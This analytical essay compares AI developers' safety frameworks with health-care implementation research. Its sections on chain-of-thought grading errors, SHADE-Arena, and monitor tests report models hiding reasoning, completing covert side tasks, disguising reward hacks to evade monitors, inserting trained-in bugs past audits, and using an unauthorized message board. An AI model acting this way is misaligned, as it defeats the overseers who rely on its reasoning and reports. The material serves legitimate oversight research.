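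*Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anesthetists, and sorts their answers with a fidelity framework much like Carroll's. Several interviewees said staff marked the checklist complete when it wasn't. One surgeon explained that nurses are "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Another pointed out that the record did not show whether anyone had asked each question or whether everyone was in the room.

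Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part in these interviews, and those with complaints may have been more eager to talk. But Gagliardi and colleagues also cite several studies in which recorded adherence was significantly higher than observed adherence. The Hospitalist summarized an editorial on the Ontario results by Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

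Ontario's results could have several explanations besides hospitals merely pretending to use a checklist that works. The 2013 compliance figures come from well after most of the operations that Urbach and colleagues compared. About three-fifths of those operations were outpatient procedures, which probably left fewer deaths to prevent. The results are also compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, so the checklist may have helped a little. It is hard to choose between these explanations without good data on what the teams did.

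How well people use a checklist may also matter more than how much of it they complete. Periop Leader, a trade publication, summarizes a study of 591 operations, of which 110 had delays, mostly because equipment was missing or broken. Teams completed about 96 percent of the checklist items whether or not there was a delay, but they completed items purposefully 77.1 percent of the time in operations with delays and 80.5 percent of the time in the others. The difference is small and may not be causal, but completion rates alone would not have shown it.

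A developer's release form could go wrong in the same way if it has a single box for "safety tests complete". The person filling it in may feel the same pressure as the nurse, especially the day before a launch. A better form would have fields for the number of attempts on each test and a link to the raw results.

Developers have one large advantage over hospitals because computers can record nearly everything a model does. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company logs most of its evaluations and every episode of reinforcement learning, meaning each attempt by the model at a task. Staff can therefore check what happened months later.

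### The accidental grading of chains of thought

Anthropic and OpenAI both found in 2026 that they had let the reward function read the model's chain of thought during some of their reinforcement learning, which they had meant to avoid.

If a model gets a low score for writing in its chain of thought that it will cheat on a task, it may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. In the second case, monitors that read chains of thought to catch bad behavior would become less useful, possibly without anyone noticing.

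OpenAI had a policy against grading chains of thought in training. Anthropic exposed the chains of thought of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, to this kind of grading, apparently because it had not settled whether avoiding it was a priority. By April 2026 its rule was firmer. Anthropic wrote that it did not train against chains of thought, with two exceptions, a mistake and some training data from earlier models that it had filtered using those models' reasoning.

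A technical error gave the reward code access to chains of thought in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes the error but doesn't explain how its staff found it.

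Anthropic found and disclosed a separate, much smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6 before it found the larger one. The smaller error affected less than 0.01 percent of episodes, mostly near the end of training.

OpenAI found its fault by building a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought and using it to scan past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders, which are models that score other models' work, had been able to read the chains of thought of several recent OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of episodes. Redwood, which researches how to keep AI models under control, could not tell whether that meant 1.5 percent of all the model's reinforcement learning or of one portion,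 so the figure may not be comparable with Anthropic's 8 percent.

As in the example of the 20 models, the score depends on what one counts. Anthropic kept chains of thought away from the reward code in about 92 percent of Mythos Preview's episodes. In a count by model, it failed with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The count by model is more informative here, because people use the whole model and can't avoid the effects of the faulty episodes.

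### Did the errors make the models harder to monitor?

Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. The error would do little harm if the reward code only checked whether, say, a spreadsheet had the right total. But in some cases the code included preference models, which judge how good a response is, and these could well have penalized a stated plan to cheat.

In one test, Anthropic replaced a model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests the model was not hiding useful information in odd wording, at least in mathematics, but the test doesn't show whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning.

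In the second, SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about zero for earlier models. The error might have contributed, but Opus 4.6 had the same error and did not show the same ability, so Mythos Preview's greater general skill is at least as likely an explanation.

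OpenAI concluded that its error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood sets out the evidence:

- Graders that could read chains of thought gave much the same scores as graders that could not.
- OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can read a model's intentions from its reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training.
- OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found no change in that measure. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
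- In separate experiments, the company graded chains of thought on purpose, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments involved more affected episodes than any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimates that this evidence removes 80 percent of the concern the news would otherwise have added. The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score each time, the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. OpenAI's overall measure would barely move.

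The reviewer puts the chance that the error made the models hide anything like this at perhaps 3 percent. If it did, a monitor could probably still catch a harmful action, because the model would still have to reason about how to carry it out. The main loss would be an early warning that the model had bad aims. Later models might also learn from its outputs to hide the same things.

In the imagined case, the grader would penalize the model in only 0.0015 percent of all episodes (1.5 percent of 0.1 percent). The review gives 0.015 percent, which is ten times too high. It argues that even such weak training pressure could change a model, because reinforcement learning at OpenAI may be so extensive that a tiny fraction of it exceeds the training in nearly all published experiments on this problem. The corrected figure weakens the argument, but outsiders can't tell by how much because OpenAI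 treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret.

OpenAI's comparison of graders could also have missed a small effect. Two graders without access to the chain of thought might disagree 3 percent of the time just because their instructions differ. A 1 percent change caused by access to the chain of thought would be too small to distinguish from that disagreement.

The evidence is therefore more reassuring the more one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer finds OpenAI's case very reasonable if the missing details are favorable, but not at all convincing if the company chose what to publish in order to reassure people. The review is fairly credible because it concedes so much, although Redwood has some interest in good relations with OpenAI. Redwood saw the report early, persuaded the company to add important details, and would like to do more such reviews.

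Redwood worries more about the process that allowed the errors. Today's models probably aren't capable enough for such a mistake to be catastrophic, but a company that keeps making similar mistakes with stronger models could badly misjudge how safe they are. Anthropic likewise says that the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

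### How many episodes would an inspector have to read?

The simplest way to look for this fault is to read a random sample of episodes. If a share *p* of episodes contains the fault, the chance that a sample of *n* episodes includes at least one faulty episode is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 8 percent of episodes contain the fault, the chance for a sample of 100 is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98 percent.

| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
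|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's larger error) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

If checking an episode takes five minutes, one person could check 100 in little more than a day. Doing this for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would almost certainly have revealed Anthropic's larger error before the company trained Mythos Preview. Checking 30,000 episodes would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work, so software such as OpenAI's scanner is better than sampling by hand for finding the rarest faults.

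The calculation makes four assumptions:

- The inspector draws episodes independently and at random from the whole training run.
- The run contains far more episodes than the sample.
- The logs show exactly what the reward function received, since the fault is invisible in the model's answers.
- The inspector recognizes the fault every time. An inspector who overlooks half the cases would need about 60,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of finding the rarest fault.

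The first assumption is the easiest to break. Faults of this kind cluster because a mistake in an environment's code affects many or all of its episodes. Suppose an inspector saves time by picking 10 environments at random and reading 10 episodes from each. If 8 percent of environments are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is only about 57 percent (1 − 0.92¹⁰), even though the inspector reads 100 episodes. After the first episode from each environment, the other nine mostly repeat what it showed.

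Clustering can also help an inspector who samples by environment. In a training run with 2,000 environments, one small environment might supply 0.01 percent of the episodes and expose the chain of thought in all of them. A random sample of 2,000 episodes would have an 18 percent chance of including any from that environment. An inspector who instead reads one episode from every environment reads the same number of episodes and is certain to find the exposure.

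Some faults appear in an environment only when a tool fails or a task runs unusually long, so checking a few episodes per environment is safer than checking one. The inspector should also sample from different stages of training, since Anthropic's smaller error occurred mostly near the end. Where possible, the first check should come before training starts, when staff can still fix the environment.

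An inspector who finds no instance of a fault in 100 random episodes can be 95 percent confident only that it affects less than about 3 percent of episodes. The inspector should not claim that the fault is absent, because a fault rate of 1.5 percent, as in GPT-5.4 Thinking, would be compatible with that result.

### Checking the inspector

An organization can measure how often an inspector misses faults by planting some. Anthropic did this with the system that monitors how its staff use Mythos Preview. The system's first stage flags suspicious records, and the second filters out 95 percent of the flags and passes the most worrying cases to a researcher. Anthropic added five records of deliberately bad behavior to a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four.

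The system detected four out of five test cases, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. It also missed two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but the second failed to pass them on, probably because it concentrates on more serious kinds of danger.

Anthropic ran a larger test of a key part of its training monitor, using examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. The monitor caught about 90 percent of the hacks often enough to rate them as severe. But when Mythos Preview rewrote records of reliably caught hacks to disguise them, with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40 percent fell below the level for a severe rating. Anthropic considers that second test unrealistically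 hard, since it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

A developer could check for exposed chains of thought in the same way. Someone would plant the fault in a few environments that the developer never uses for real training, without telling the inspectors which ones, and then count how many the inspectors find.

### High scores for practices that don't work

A perfect fidelity score can't show that a practice works. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to start putting bugs into code after people had used it several times with the same memory file. Anthropic's usual alignment audit, which is supposed to reveal bad behavior before release, missed this because the behavior did not arise in the situations the auditors tested. There is no suggestion that they skipped any steps.

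The audit still has some value despite this failure. It had found the misaligned models in Anthropic's three earlier exercises, and the company's monitoring did detect this model's harmful behavior. Anthropic found the gap by testing the audit on a case where the company already knew the right answer. Records of how carefully staff carried out the audit could not have revealed it.

The rule against grading chains of thought has a similar limit. A company could follow it in every episode and still end up with models whose reasoning is hard to monitor. Redwood Research gives two reasons. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of old ones, which can pass on bad habits of reasoning. Grading only a model's final answers can also change its reasoning, because the effects of training on the answers carry over to it. The reviewer thinks either effect could plausibly be larger than the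 effect of OpenAI's small error, and warns activists and company staff not to focus too heavily on this one rule.

A developer therefore needs to measure the result as well as the practice. For a rule against exposing chains of thought, it could record how many episodes exposed them and test how much information a monitor can get from them. If no episodes exposed them and that amount still falls, the rule is not enough. If many episodes exposed them, the developer can't yet tell how well the rule works.

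Measuring a practice can also change it. Once a fidelity score affects promotions or launch dates, people will look for easy ways to raise it. Marking unfinished checklists complete, as the nurses did, is one. A developer judged on coverage could test every model quickly instead of testing the riskiest ones thoroughly. One judged on hours of red-teaming could record more hours without finding more problems. The two developer examples are hypothetical, but neither would require falsifying a record.

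Anthropic already guards against a related problem in its models, which can learn to pass a particular test without behaving better elsewhere. When staff find a fault, they build a simple new test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a fix. They train the model on data that differs from the test, and keep the original audits and monitoring out of the process so that these can still show whether the model's behavior has improved. A company could similarly use routine records to manage its staff's work and unannounced inspections to check whether those records are true.

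## When is a changed commitment an adaptation, and when is it drift?

Measuring fidelity to a safety framework requires a fixed text to compare with the work, but AI developers keep rewriting their frameworks. A company can therefore weaken a rule and then comply with it fully. Companies still need to revise their rules, though, or they will end up enforcing some that no longer make sense.

Implementation researchers distinguish adaptation from drift. An adaptation is a deliberate change that fits a practice to its setting while keeping its core components, the parts it needs in order to work. Drift is a change, often gradual or unrecorded, that weakens or removes a core component.

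### Should a practice stay as its authors wrote it?

Many researchers hold that departures from a program's original design dilute its effect. In *Implementation Matters*, Durlak and DuPre (2008) reviewed more than 500 studies of prevention and health promotion programs and found that average benefits were at least two to three times as large when staff carried out the program carefully. Barnoski (2004) evaluated a family therapy for young offenders in Washington State and found that it reduced felony reoffending by 38 percent when therapists delivered it competently, but had no benefit when they didn't.

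These comparisons don't prove that fidelity caused the better results. Therapist competence wasn't randomly assigned, and a clinic that follows a manual closely may also have better staff. Durlak and DuPre also found that programs often worked at around 60 percent implementation, and that no study had documented perfect implementation.

Chambers, Glasgow and Stange (2013) take the other side in *The Dynamic Sustainability Framework*. A trial tests a practice with particular patients, staff and technology, and these keep changing after the trial ends, so a practice that stays the same fits them less and less well. Chambers and colleagues want staff to keep measuring results and adjusting the practice, and they reject the assumption that a practice is at its best in the trial and can only get worse.

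*A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) offers some support. In studies that compared a culturally adapted treatment with the unadapted version, patients who received the adapted one did better by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. But these were mostly planned adaptations, so we can't infer much from the result about the changes that busy staff make to save time. Kumpfer, Alvarado and colleagues (2002) examined less careful changes in five studies of a course for families. Shortening the course or cutting core content raised retention by up to 40 percent but worsened the results.

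Organizers who counted only attendance would have called those changes a success. Continual adjustment is safe only if someone measures the result that matters, which is much harder for an AI developer than for a hospital. A hospital can count infections after it changes a checklist, but a developer that relaxes a rule against catastrophic misuse will probably see no catastrophe for a long time, whether or not the change was wise. No trial showed that the original rule worked, either. Outsiders therefore have to judge a revision mostly by the company's reasoning and by how it made the change.

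### Function and form

In *Complex interventions*, Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004) suggest reconciling the two sides by distinguishing a component's function from its form. In a program to educate patients about depression, researchers could fix the form by requiring every clinic to hand out the same information kit. Or they could fix the function by requiring every clinic to inform its patients in a way that suits local languages and literacy. Under the second approach, a clinic can replace the kit with a video and still be faithful to the program, but it isn't faithful if it gives the kit to patients who can't read it.

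An early change at Anthropic shows how this applies to a safety commitment. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from new tools and further training. It stated that the function of the whole scheme was to "avoid ever training a model that presents risks we aren't prepared to handle".

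Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024. The next version of the policy extended the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and that the delay had let its staff draw out the model's abilities more fully.

The six-month interval changes the original commitment but may serve its purpose better, since two careful tests a year could reveal more than four hasty ones. Anthropic also kept the fourfold trigger. Whether six months is short enough depends on how much a model can improve in that time without more training compute. In version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after training were worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, six months of improvements would multiply effective compute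 by about 1.7 (√3), well below the fourfold trigger. But this is a rough average, and a single new technique could bring a larger jump. Missing a deadline by three days is a weak reason to extend the interval by three months. The rushed testing is a better reason, though it could equally have justified hiring more testers.

A commitment's function is a useful standard for judging changes to it only if the company describes that function narrowly. A company can claim that almost any revision serves "reducing catastrophic risk", including one that ends testing to free up staff for other safety work.

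### Recording a change

*The FRAME* (Wiltsey Stirman, Baumann and Miller, 2019) is a scheme for documenting changes to health practices. It covers when someone made the change, whether they planned it, who decided on it, what they changed and for whom. It also covers the kind of change, such as shortening, adding or substituting something, and whether it preserved the core components.

The last question is why the change was made, and here FRAME separates the goal of a change from the circumstances that led to it. For example, after its funder reduces its budget, a clinic may cut a course of therapy from twelve sessions to eight with the goal of keeping more patients to the end. A record that gives only the goal leaves out the budget cut, which also helps explain the change.

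FRAME helps people describe a change, but not judge whether it was good. They also need to know the core components to use it. Researchers can sometimes find these by testing a therapy with and without a particular part. Nobody has done this for a frontier safety framework, so people can honestly disagree about what its core is.

### Drift in daily work

FRAME also has a category for unplanned changes, but staff can record a change only if they notice it. Two sociological studies of disasters explain how large departures can build up without anyone deciding to make them.

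*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers designed the joints on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. They analyzed the damage, concluded the joint still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. They found more damage after later flights and accepted that too. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and all seven crew members died.

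Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat as normal what they once treated as a warning. Vaughan rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule, because NASA and its contractor had discussed the damage in formal reviews and largely followed their own procedures. A written record is therefore not enough to prevent drift. At each review, people compared the damage with what they had already accepted, when they should have compared it with the original design.

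*Friendly Fire* (Snook, 2000) describes a different process, practical drift, in which local practice slowly separates from written procedure. In April 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Written orders required fighters to check the area before other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews had started flying in first. The helicopters were also using a different identification code and radio frequency from the fighters. These local arrangements had caused no accident in about three years. Practical drift is most dangerous when several groups have to work together, because each assumes the others still follow the original rules.

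No comparable study of an AI developer exists. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that models were using an unauthorized message board and let the evaluation continue. This could be an example of normalization, or they may have made one bad decision. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how staff had reacted to earlier, similar alerts.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Published frameworks are easier to study than daily work because the old versions survive. The table follows one promise through four versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*: the original, version 2.1, version 3.0 (the 2026 rewrite), and version 3.4.

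| Version | On pausing | On rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind | Other companies' dangerous models are no excuse; Anthropic might loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.1, March 2025 | "we will pause training" if a model in training would need security that is not yet in place | If a rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
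| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures | On its stronger recommendations for the industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two cases; in others, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | The same conditions |

A "highly capable" model here is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The two cases in version 3.0 leave a large gap. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither case applies and Anthropic has not promised to delay.

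Most public criticism concerns version 3.0, but an important change came earlier. The original policy told staff to ignore other companies' models when judging the danger of Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the think tank GovAI, traces the broader exception for rivals to the second version, from October 2024. Anthropic's change log lists eleven notable changes in that version, but not this exception.

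Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite:

- Its thresholds proved more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But these tests can't show that the risk is high either, and slower laboratory studies finish after stronger models have come out.
- Governments have been slow to act on AI safety, so Anthropic can't count on a law that would make its rivals take the same precautions.
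- One company may be unable to meet the higher security levels alone. Anthropic cites RAND, a research institute, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible".

The policy itself added that if Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

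Anthropic also added new obligations. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It kept its existing safeguards.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic "broke promises that many people relied upon". Anthropic's defenders can reply that earlier versions always allowed for revision and that version 2 had an exception for rivals. But Anthropic had encouraged people to take the promise seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

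Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to the change but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the third, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a report admitting to high risk would attract much less attention. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

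Their case for honesty is persuasive, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the whole promise. OpenAI released Astra soon after its two-week training pause, which suggests that a single company can withstand a short pause. This example isn't evidence either way about a pause of several years, which the highest security levels might require. Anthropic could have kept a promise to make short pauses while admitting that it would not make long ones.

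### OpenAI on its rivals and Google DeepMind on its thresholds

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. It had no exception for rivals' actions. In April 2025, OpenAI added one, saying that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

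OpenAI presents this as a response to changes at the frontier. The reasoning is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm than before. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected more broadly that the new text "isn't much of a commitment", because it leaves questions open about the level of assurance.

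Stelling and colleagues explain that the main danger of such clauses is that when companies set their standards relative to one another, each company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the standard for the rest. OpenAI's conditions limit this but may not stop it. Suppose five developers in turn each make a change that raises overall risk by 3 percent, and each judges that increase not meaningful. Total risk rises by about 16 percent (1.03⁵), although every company has kept its own rule. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, raises the opposite concern, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

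Google DeepMind made several changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025. Stelling and colleagues compare the texts.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| The safety case, or argument that a model is safe enough | It "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
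| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Rivals | No provision | Google DeepMind may consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models |

The dropped dates in the first row may matter more than the dropped number. The years 2020 to 2024 are a fixed baseline, but "historical rates" could come to include years in which AI had already sped up research. A later model would then have to speed up research even more to cross the threshold.

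Stelling and colleagues found no published justification for the four changes, though there could be good reasons for all of them. For example, a company might not want to rewrite its framework each time it reorganizes its councils. Google DeepMind has also strengthened other parts of its framework. The Future of Life Institute credits it with adding coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment.

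Here is how the three revisions look under FRAME's main questions. The answers on core components are judgments.

| Question | Anthropic on pausing | OpenAI on rivals | Google DeepMind on thresholds and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| When? | February 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Planned? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What kind of change? | Made a promise conditional on rivals | Added an exception | Made specific wording general |
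| Goal given? | Lower risk from the whole industry | Respond to changes in risk | None found for these changes |
| Circumstances given? | Competition, slow governments, ambiguous tests, unattainable security | A rival's release without safeguards | None found |
| Did the core survive? | No, if the core is a halt when safeguards fall behind | Yes, if OpenAI applies its conditions strictly | Unclear, because the new wording is too general |

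### What outsiders can tell

Stelling and colleagues conclude that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish an adaptation from a weakened commitment. They found similar changes at xAI. Its draft framework of February 2025 committed it to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August the wording was "we may notify". Such an edit doesn't prove that practice got worse, because a company may simplify its public text while it strengthens its internal procedures. But it does leave the public less to hold the company to. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 as evidence that companies can do better.

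The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's index is harsher. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers call this a "moving goalpost" and argue that it has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They want Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several well-resourced companies in different countries stopped together.

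The phrase "moving goalpost" implies that a company moved a target because it was about to miss it, which fits some of these changes better than others. Anthropic's later edits show how much revisions can vary. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 reduced who must receive the fully unredacted reports, requiring at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

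Anthropic also narrowed the threshold for automated research in version 3.4. The threshold is now not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, which would not yet have begun in that case. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had already reworded the same threshold in version 3.1, and Vaughan's account of NASA suggests comparing each new wording with the original as well as with the previous one.

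### A short test for revisions

The research on adaptation and drift suggests four questions to ask about a revision. They are an inference from that research, and nobody has tested how well they work.

1. Did the company name the rule's function before it changed the rule? If not, it can choose whatever function the new text happens to serve.
2. Has it published a reason, and evidence, for each change that loosens a requirement?
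3. Did it make the change before the rule began to bind? A company that waits until a rule is about to hold up a launch has a strong motive to find fault with it.
4. Did someone who doesn't stand to gain approve the change? In medical research, scientists usually need an ethics committee's approval before they alter the protocol of a trial.

Even a small edit can look suspicious because of its timing. The security standard in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy required protection against theft of model weights by most of the company's own employees. Version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover, in the same month that Anthropic first activated it. Anthropic explained that it was mainly concerned about many users getting help with weapons, and that this was more likely to happen through people bypassing a model's safeguards than through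 an employee stealing the model. This may well be correct, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

Version 3.0 is a harder case for the test.

Anthropic named the commitment's function beforehand. The 2023 policy was meant to keep Anthropic from training models whose risks it wasn't prepared to handle, and it ruled out using rivals' models as an excuse. Version 3.0 instead concerns the risk from the industry as a whole. Anthropic describes its previous policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", although version 2 had already made an exception for rivals.

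**Anthropic mostly gave reasons and evidence for its changes.** It explained the main change at length and gave evidence that its thresholds were ambiguous, but much less evidence that a pause would make the world less safe. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy without explanation.

**Anthropic changed its policy before the rule applied, but only just.** It wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Two weeks earlier, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with the duty to make a detailed case for safety once a model crossed it. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on some of the same risks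 for Opus 4.6, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work.

Anthropic's rules make approval of policy changes partly independent of the people who propose them. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. However, the board has a duty to the company, and the trust can advise on revisions but not veto them.

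Version 3.0 does fairly well on procedure, and much better than Google DeepMind's unexplained edits, but it removes what Anthropic presented as the most notable part of its policy. If the function was to keep Anthropic's own models within safe limits, a risk report can't replace a halt, because the company can publish the report and carry on. By the definitions used here, that makes the change drift, though an unusually open and deliberate case. Someone who thinks the function was always to reduce risk worldwide could call it an adaptation, but would have to explain why the 2023 policy required staff to disregard other companies' models.

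## What helps practice follow a commitment?

Health researchers have run hundreds of trials of ways to get clinicians to follow recommendations. Most of the common methods help only slightly. A few programs have done much better, and it isn't always clear why. AI developers use some similar methods, such as internal audits and reporting channels for staff, but no one appears to have run a controlled test of any of them at a frontier developer.

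In 2015 Powell and colleagues published a list of 73 implementation strategies, which a panel of experts had helped them name and define. The list, known as ERIC (Expert Recommendations for Implementing Change), ranges from reminding clinicians and preparing local champions to changing liability laws. It gives researchers a shared vocabulary, but a strategy can be on the list without any evidence that it works.

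### Feedback, reminders, education and tailoring

Four strategies have been tested in enough trials for reviewers to estimate an average effect. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (Ivers and colleagues, 2026) covers 292 randomized trials. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pools 122 trials of on-screen reminders and similar tools. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021) covers 215 studies of courses and seminars. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (2026) covers 79 trials of strategies chosen to fit barriers identified beforehand.

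The gains in this table are percentage points, mostly in the share of patients who received the recommended care.

| Strategy | Compared with | Average gain | How much results varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | No feedback | 6.2 points | The middle half of results ran from 0 to 8.6 |
| Computer reminders | Usual care | 5.8 points | The best quarter of trials gained 10 to 62 |
| Educational meetings | No meetings | 6.8 points | The middle half of results ran from 0.3 to 13 |
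| Tailored strategies | Untailored strategies | Odds ratio of 1.49, or about 10 points if half of patients would otherwise get the care | Widely |

These improvements are small. In the reminder trials, a median of 39 percent of patients in the comparison groups received the recommended care, so a typical reminder would raise the share to about 45 percent, and most patients would still not receive that care. Patients' health improved even less, with a median gain of 0.3 points in the 30 trials that reported results such as reaching a blood pressure target.

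The averages also make a typical result look better than it is. Half of the results for audit and feedback showed a gain of 2.7 points or less. Feedback did more where clinicians had more room to improve, and Cochrane also found larger effects when it:

- measured each person's own work rather than a team's;
- compared that work with the best performers or a benchmark (a comparison with the average made no clear difference);
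- involved a respected colleague whom the person already knew;
- included a conversation, not just a written report or a lecture;
- came with a specific plan for improvement.

Most of these findings come from comparing one trial with another, so the trials with good action plans may have been better in other ways too. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected.

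If the same pattern holds at AI developers, a quarterly slide showing the whole company that 80 percent of required tests finished on time would probably change little. It would be better for someone the team leads respect to show each lead their team's figure next to the best team's and agree with them on what to change.

Computer reminders worked better when doctors had to enter a reason for ignoring them. Kwan and colleagues found that systems with this feature gained 4.8 points more than the rest. That result is uncertain, since the plausible range runs from 0.1 to 9.6 points and the feature dropped out of their final statistical model. Systems that let the doctor carry out the recommended action on the spot gained 4.4 points more. Many systems may also do little because clinicians don't use them, which Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) investigated in *Do providers use computerized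 clinical decision support systems?*

Education did about as well as feedback and reminders, which is a little surprising because many doctors already know the guidelines they fail to follow. This may be partly because the analysis includes packages that consisted mainly, but not entirely, of meetings. The median effect on patients' health was only 0.1 points.

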